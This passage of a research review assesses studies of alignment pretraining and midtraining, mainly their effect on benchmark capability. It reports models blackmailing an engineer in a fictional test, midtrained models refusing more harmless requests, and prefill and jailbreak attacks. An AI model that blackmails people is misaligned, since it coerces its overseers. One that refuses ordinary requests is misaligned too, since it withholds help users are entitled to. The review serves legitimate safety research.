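In their abstract, Brazilek and Tidmarsh report "no degradation in standard safety benchmarks or capabilities". The only capability test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage from four options. The model without the documents scored 0.77 and the model with them scored 0.79. They give ±0.042 for both scores, describe these as 95% intervals, and report a p-value of 0.733.

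These figures do not fit together. If ±0.042 were a 95% interval, the p-value would be about 0.5. The published p-value is what one would get from 77 and 79 correct answers out of 100, and in that case 0.042 is the standard error. The difference is then

2 ± 1.96 × √(4.2² + 4.1²) = 2 ± 11.5 points.

The data would be compatible with anything from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 13.5. If the published intervals are correct, the range is from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8. Neither range supports a claim of unchanged capability beyond this one test, and even on this test a substantial loss remains possible.

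Brazilek and Tidmarsh used instruction-tuned models for the test because the base model "always got 0 on every benchmark". A model that guesses on HellaSwag should score about 25%, so a score of zero probably means the evaluation program could not find a usable answer in the base model's text. Scoring the options by the probability the model assigns to each would have avoided this problem and allowed a comparison of the base models.

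Unlike most of the larger experiments, the study includes a control with neutral synthetic text. The researchers trained another model on documents about urban density, generated by the same procedure. On ANIMA, the animal-welfare model scored higher overall than this control (55.7% against 44.8%), but lower on whether its recommendations were practical (p = 0.005). The researchers suspect it sometimes avoided engaging with questions in which animals could be harmed. This may be a small loss of helpfulness, but the result falls just short of significance after correction for testing 13 criteria. They report no HellaSwag score for the urban-density model.

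Similar training has since lowered scores on a broader set of tests. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) took models that had already been post-trained and trained them on synthetic documents about four unusual AI behaviours, including concern for animal welfare. The average score across GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval and two tests of tool use fell by 5.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 6.1 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

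They also tried grafting, their name for training the added weights on the base model and then transferring them to the post-trained one. This reduced the loss to 3.4 points in the smaller model but made almost no difference in the larger one, which lost 6.0. Such training can therefore cause losses that 100 HellaSwag questions are too few to rule out. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used different documents, models and amounts of training, however, so these results do not show that the animal-welfare model got worse.

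### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported a larger benefit from documents that explain how an AI should behave and why. The Anthropic researchers trained Claude models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on text about the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and act. In a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the best mix of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

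Most of the documents did not resemble that scenario. Performance on open questions about Claude's values also tracked the blackmail results, which suggests that the models did more than memorise the text. A corpus of over 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. OpenAI used a similar amount of text, so quantity alone probably does not explain its weaker results.

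To test whether the benefit lasts, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model. Three had trained on constitution documents, two of them with additional high-quality conversations. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout. They also did better on measures of admirable behaviour, so the improvement did not come only from doing less.

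This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because the reinforcement learning had different aims. Anthropic trained its models to be harmless, whereas OpenAI trained its models to solve reasoning problems and included no safety data. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described principles and character, while OpenAI's described choices in particular dilemmas. Testing each set of documents with each kind of reinforcement learning could distinguish between these explanations.

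Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a capability comparison between models trained with and without the documents. The work is therefore evidence of a lasting safety benefit, but not of unchanged capability. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. As with PaLM 2's toxicity tags, use in production does not show how large any loss of capability was. Anthropic also changed other parts of its training over the same period, so later models' benchmark scores do not show the effect of the documents alone.

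In a side result, the researchers finetuned Claude on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced misaligned behaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test scenarios. Adding less text should reduce the risk of side effects, but only capability scores for both models could confirm that.

### Midtraining on specifications

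Model Spec Midtraining, a 2026 method by Chloe Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to a developer's written specification. It trains a base model on documents about the specification before training it on examples of good behaviour. Baines and colleagues reproduced parts of this work and ran their own experiments with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They also checked capability in the largest, GLM-4.5-Air, after midtraining on 190 million tokens.

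One version was trained on documents about the charter, another on documents about maximising profit, and a control on ordinary text. Baines and colleagues report that MMLU scores stayed largely unchanged, while IFEval scores fell slightly in the charter and profit versions. They show the scores only in charts. The slight fall could be chance, because IFEval, unlike MMLU, is too small to reveal a loss of one or two points. They did only one training run for most settings.

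The benefit was also fragile. After training on assignments consistent with either motive, the charter version followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the charter and profit conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 training assignments (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the rate dropped to 13%. A nearly flat MMLU score gives a developer limited reassurance if such a small change in later training can undo the safety gain.

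The same check showed changes that ordinary benchmarks do not measure. The midtrained models refused somewhat more harmless requests. When asked repeatedly to choose between two things, they had weaker preferences and switched their answers more often when the order of the options changed.

Nutter and colleagues found a similar loss of consistency. They also found that a 14-billion-parameter model became more inclined to treat unrelated fictions as real after training on their documents, which mentioned invented companies and products as if they were real. The average probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, or to 25% with grafting. Alignment documents often contain invented laboratories, researchers and AI systems, so developers who use them should test for this problem separately.

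## August 2026: First-person reflections added throughout pretraining

In most of the experiments so far, the changed model differed from its baseline in more than the safety intervention. Minder and colleagues removed many of these differences in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents and compared the resulting models with others trained on the same documents in the same order. The abstract reports better alignment "while preserving capabilities", but the discussion mentions a small capability drop in some of the larger models.

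### Comments based on a written constitution

The comments, which the researchers call reflections, apply a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. The researchers scored their corpus with SafeLM's classifier and selected every document with a harm score of 3 or more, along with an equal amount of text from harmless documents. This selection came to 51.4 million documents for the larger models. The classifier also gave false alarms below the highest score. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the rating for 85% of the sampled documents scored 3 and 98% of those scored 4.

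Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, then wrote a reflection for each document. In an earlier forum post, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain that a reflection on a harmful text describes what is wrong with it and cites the relevant articles, while a reflection on a harmless text mentions something done well or raises no objection. For example, if a web page published a woman's home address to shame her, the reflection would object, in the assistant's voice, to exposing private details without consent and cite article 1.5, on privacy.

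Reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mix. Each appears at a random point in its document, after the special token that later marks the assistant's turns in a chat. The researchers prevented the model from using the reflection as context for the rest of the document and numbered the later tokens as if the reflection were not there. The model therefore never predicts ordinary text from a reflection, which should limit the kind of disruption that frequent toxicity tags may have caused in earlier models.

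### Five versions of each model

The researchers trained five versions at each of two sizes:

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary documents |
| Filtered | The same documents, with no learning from those that scored 3 or more |
| Early | Reflections throughout pretraining |
| Late | The baseline's training until the last tenth, then a final stage with reflections |
| Early and late | Reflections throughout, then the same final stage |

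The filtered version's training data kept the harmful documents in place with the loss masked on them, so every batch still lined up with the baseline's. In its final stage, the late version saw the selected documents a second time but learned only from the reflections, so the early and late versions learned from exactly the same tokens at different times. All versions then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

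The smaller models have 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger ones have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, one run took

C = 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 1.0 × 10²¹ operations

at the smaller size, and

C = 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 9.0 × 10²¹ operations

at the larger one, which is about 50% more than SafeLM's training took.

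This is the most closely matched design of any experiment discussed here, but some differences remain:

- The versions with reflections learned from 2.7 billion tokens that the baseline did not have. Where the others have a reflection, the baseline has padding.
- A model more than ten times as large wrote those tokens, and smaller models can benefit from such text whatever its message. At the smaller size, the researchers trained a useful control in which short summaries replaced the reflections. They report its alignment and resistance to attack, but their capability charts cover only the five main versions.
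- The final stage of the late versions was almost three times as long as the one it replaced, with 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000 at the larger size. Each selected document took up a whole training sequence, most of which carried no loss.
- Each version is a single pretraining run. The published error bars leave out variation between seeds, as the researchers state.

Generating the reflections for the larger models took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain one of those models. The late versions needed another 20% of pretraining compute because their final stage was longer, though the researchers note that packing the documents more tightly would avoid most of this.

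### What the capability tests could detect

Minder and colleagues tested the base models on the same nine benchmarks as SafeLM. They tested the post-trained models on seven, including HellaSwag and IFEval, which they did not use for the base models. The table gives the number of worked examples in each prompt and the widest possible 95% interval for a difference between two models, assuming independent answers and the usual question counts.

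| Benchmark | Examples, base | Examples, post-trained | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 0 | ±1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10 | 10 | ±4.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 10 | 10 | ±2.8 |
| PIQA | 0 | 0 | ±3.2 |
| HellaSwag | – | 0 | ±1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | – | ±4.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | – | ±6.2 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | – | ±1.3 |
| Winogrande | 5 | – | ±3.9 |
| GSM8K | 3 | 3 | ±3.8 |
| IFEval | – | 0 | ±6.0 |

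The researchers describe capability as "broadly similar" across all five versions, at both sizes and before and after post-training. They show each version's scores only in bar charts and set no margin in advance. The average has an interval of about ±1.2 points for the base models and ±1.3 for the post-trained ones, so two equal averages would support parity within slightly more than one point, leaving aside variation between runs.

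Several of these tests probably have floor effects. When the researchers asked their post-trained models to answer with a letter from A to D, the models chose A about 95% of the time, whatever the options said. For their own test of constitution following, the researchers cancelled this bias by showing each question in four rotated orders and adding up the probabilities. The standard MMLU program uses a single order. A model that nearly always answers A will score about 25% on it, however much it knows, so an unchanged MMLU score would be weak evidence about these models' capability.

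The smaller base models may also score too low on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K for a loss to show, since SafeLM scored near the floor on both after training on six times as much text. ARC-Easy, PIQA, HellaSwag and TriviaQA are more likely to reveal a loss, but the researchers gave TriviaQA only to the base models. After post-training, MMLU was the main test of broad factual knowledge.

Scoring by answer probabilities can also miss changes in how readily a model answers. On 60 of the constitution questions, the early version gave the four answer letters a combined probability of 60%, compared with 86% for the baseline. The score doesn't reflect this drop because it depends only on how the letters rank against each other. But the lower probability suggests that the early version would more often begin its reply with something other than a letter, which a program expecting a letter might mark wrong.

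Changing the post-training data made little difference to capability. Average scores changed by at most 1.6 points when the original answers replaced the ones rewritten to match the reflections.

### A drop in the late versions of the larger model

In their discussion, Minder and colleagues report "a small capability drop for the midtraining variants at the larger scale", which they did not see at the smaller one. The drop affects both the version with late reflections and the one with early and late reflections. The abstract's claim therefore fits the early version better than the method as a whole. The other two versions still matter to developers because they were the most resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The text does not give the size of the drop or name the benchmarks.

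The researchers suggest two possible explanations, random variation and limited capacity. Random variation is less plausible here than in most single-run comparisons because the late version continues from a checkpoint of the baseline, so the two share their initial weights and the first 90% of their training. Their results can differ only because of the final stage, post-training and the choice of questions. Based on the variation Gao and colleagues measured when they repeated only the end of a run, two such runs would score within about 0.3 points of each other.

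The combined version also continues from a checkpoint of the early one, so the experiment contains two such pairs. If all five scores were in random order, the two versions with the late stage would have the two lowest scores one time in ten, so chance could still explain the drop, especially one of less than a point. Repeating the late stage with a new data order would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, less than a third of a full run.

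A shortage of capacity, in which storing the assistant's values leaves a model less room for facts, does not explain why only late reflections reduced capability. The early version learned from the same reflections and adopted the constitution's values more thoroughly, yet the researchers report no drop for it. A shortage should also affect the 1.7-billion-parameter models at least as much as the larger ones. Model size may have mattered because the smaller models had less to store, with 59 training tokens per parameter compared with 167 in the larger ones.

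The longer final stage is a third possible cause, though the researchers do not discuss it as one. The learning rate falls to zero during this stage, and the data a model sees then can strongly influence it. In the late versions, roughly 70% of the training sequences in this stage taught the model only to write reflections, which could weaken other abilities even in a model with capacity to spare. However, the proportion was about the same at both sizes, so this explanation also has to account for why the smaller models showed no drop.

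A floor effect could be one cause, because the same proportional damage is easier to detect in a model that knows more. To separate the causes, researchers could run the same long stage with document summaries instead of reflections. An equal drop would suggest that the training schedule was responsible, and a smaller drop would suggest that the reflections were.

Either way, small studies would become weaker evidence about large models. If the damage grows with scale, parity at 124 million or 1.7 billion parameters is little evidence of parity in production models. If the damage is constant but visible only in models with more knowledge, the earlier studies may have missed losses in their own models. Minder and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in their forum post on the first 1.7-billion-parameter runs, where they saw no apparent loss but said it was hard to assess at that size.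 The post compared the baseline, filtered and early versions on five benchmarks, but not the late one.

The smaller models also had a different architecture from the larger ones and used an earlier set of 10 million reflections. One run of each version at two sizes is not enough to establish a trend. Testing the larger size was still worthwhile, because the early version's advantage over the late one on unfamiliar moral dilemmas was about 4 percentage points at the smaller size and 19 at the larger.

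Minder and colleagues kept the document order fixed and report no drop from early reflections. This fits Tice and colleagues' suggestion that a changed data order may have caused the losses in their early models. However, Minder and colleagues also added only about half as much synthetic text, and it was of a different kind.

### Safety verdicts between text segments

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) described a related method with much shorter annotations. The researchers split each document into segments of up to 100 words. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters labeled each segment either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm, and a program inserted the label directly after the segment. The researchers also added an end-of-text marker after every unsafe label so that the model would learn to stop once it had written something harmful.

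The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, the same model size and number of tokens as for the smaller models with reflections. In one attack, they supplied the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The share of harmful answers was 64% for the baseline, 18% for the model with verdicts only in post-training, and 7% for the model with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, so pretraining accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

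The table gives the capability results, including those for a variant in which each verdict comes with a short hint about the next segment's content. The average covers ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA. The next two columns come from 300 everyday requests in the Alpaca collection. They show how often a judge preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's, and how often the model helped instead of refusing.

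| Model | Average of six tests | Preferred answers | Helpful answers | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.6 | 23.3% | 93.7% | 27.4% |
| Verdicts | 46.8 | 22.3% | 96.0% | 28.1% |
| Verdicts and hints | 48.8 | 22.3% | 92.7% | 28.3% |

Li and colleagues call the scores comparable. With verdicts alone, the average fell by 0.8 points, with an interval of up to ±1.6 if the answers are independent, so they detected no difference, but a loss of two points remains possible. The intervals are wider in the other columns, at about ±7 points for preferred answers, ±4 for helpful ones and ±5 for IFEval. The researchers do not give the six scores separately, so gains and losses could cancel out in the average, and they report no repeated pretraining runs. None of their tests measures mathematics or free-form recall of facts.

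Adding hints raised the average by 2.0 points over verdicts alone, which is slightly more than the noise from the choice of questions. A model with 20 billion parameters wrote the hints after reading the segment they describe. They may therefore have taught the smaller model something about how texts continue, regardless of safety. If so, the model with hints could outscore the baseline even if the verdicts themselves reduced capability. Training a model with hints but no verdicts would separate the two effects.

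Annotating the text with both verdicts and hints took about 3,200 GPU-hours. Pretraining one of Minder and colleagues' models of the same size on the same number of tokens took about 790 GPU-hours. The GPUs differ somewhat, but at this scale the annotation clearly took more compute than the training.

The researchers also built an artificial medical world in which invented drugs cause safe or unsafe outcomes, and trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world. Only explanations of how to cause an unsafe outcome counted as harmful. Removing all text about unsafe outcomes lowered general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%, while a model with verdicts reached 75.0%. But according to the appendix, the accuracy test included questions about drugs with unsafe outcomes, so at least part of the 20-point drop comes directly from removing the answers. The result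 fairly illustrates how a broad filter can remove useful medical knowledge, but it doesn't measure what filtering does to ordinary benchmarks.

### Midtraining experiments in September and October

O'Brien and colleagues made a more limited capability claim in September 2026. They compared several midtraining interventions after finetuning the models in a way that can cause broad misalignment. To check whether differences in misalignment merely reflected damaged models, they used eight tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, IFEval, CUTE, PIQA, PopQA and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

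Most scores fell within what the researchers call a "narrow band". They conclude that catastrophic losses are not an obvious explanation for their main results. The comparison can support that conclusion, but it cannot rule out small losses. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The error bars for the interventions show variation across five styles of finetuning and do not measure how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the midtraining.

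*Safety Mid-Training* (October 2026) describes a method that presents safety as part of general reasoning. A model turns both safety prompts and ordinary reasoning prompts into documents with the same structure, then writes a chain of reasoning for each. A judge checks the reasoning against the document, the safety label and a reference answer, and only examples that pass enter the training set. The ordinary examples could raise benchmark scores by themselves, so a base model without this stage would be too weak a baseline. A fairer baseline would be midtrained on the same number of tokens, drawn only from the ordinary examples.
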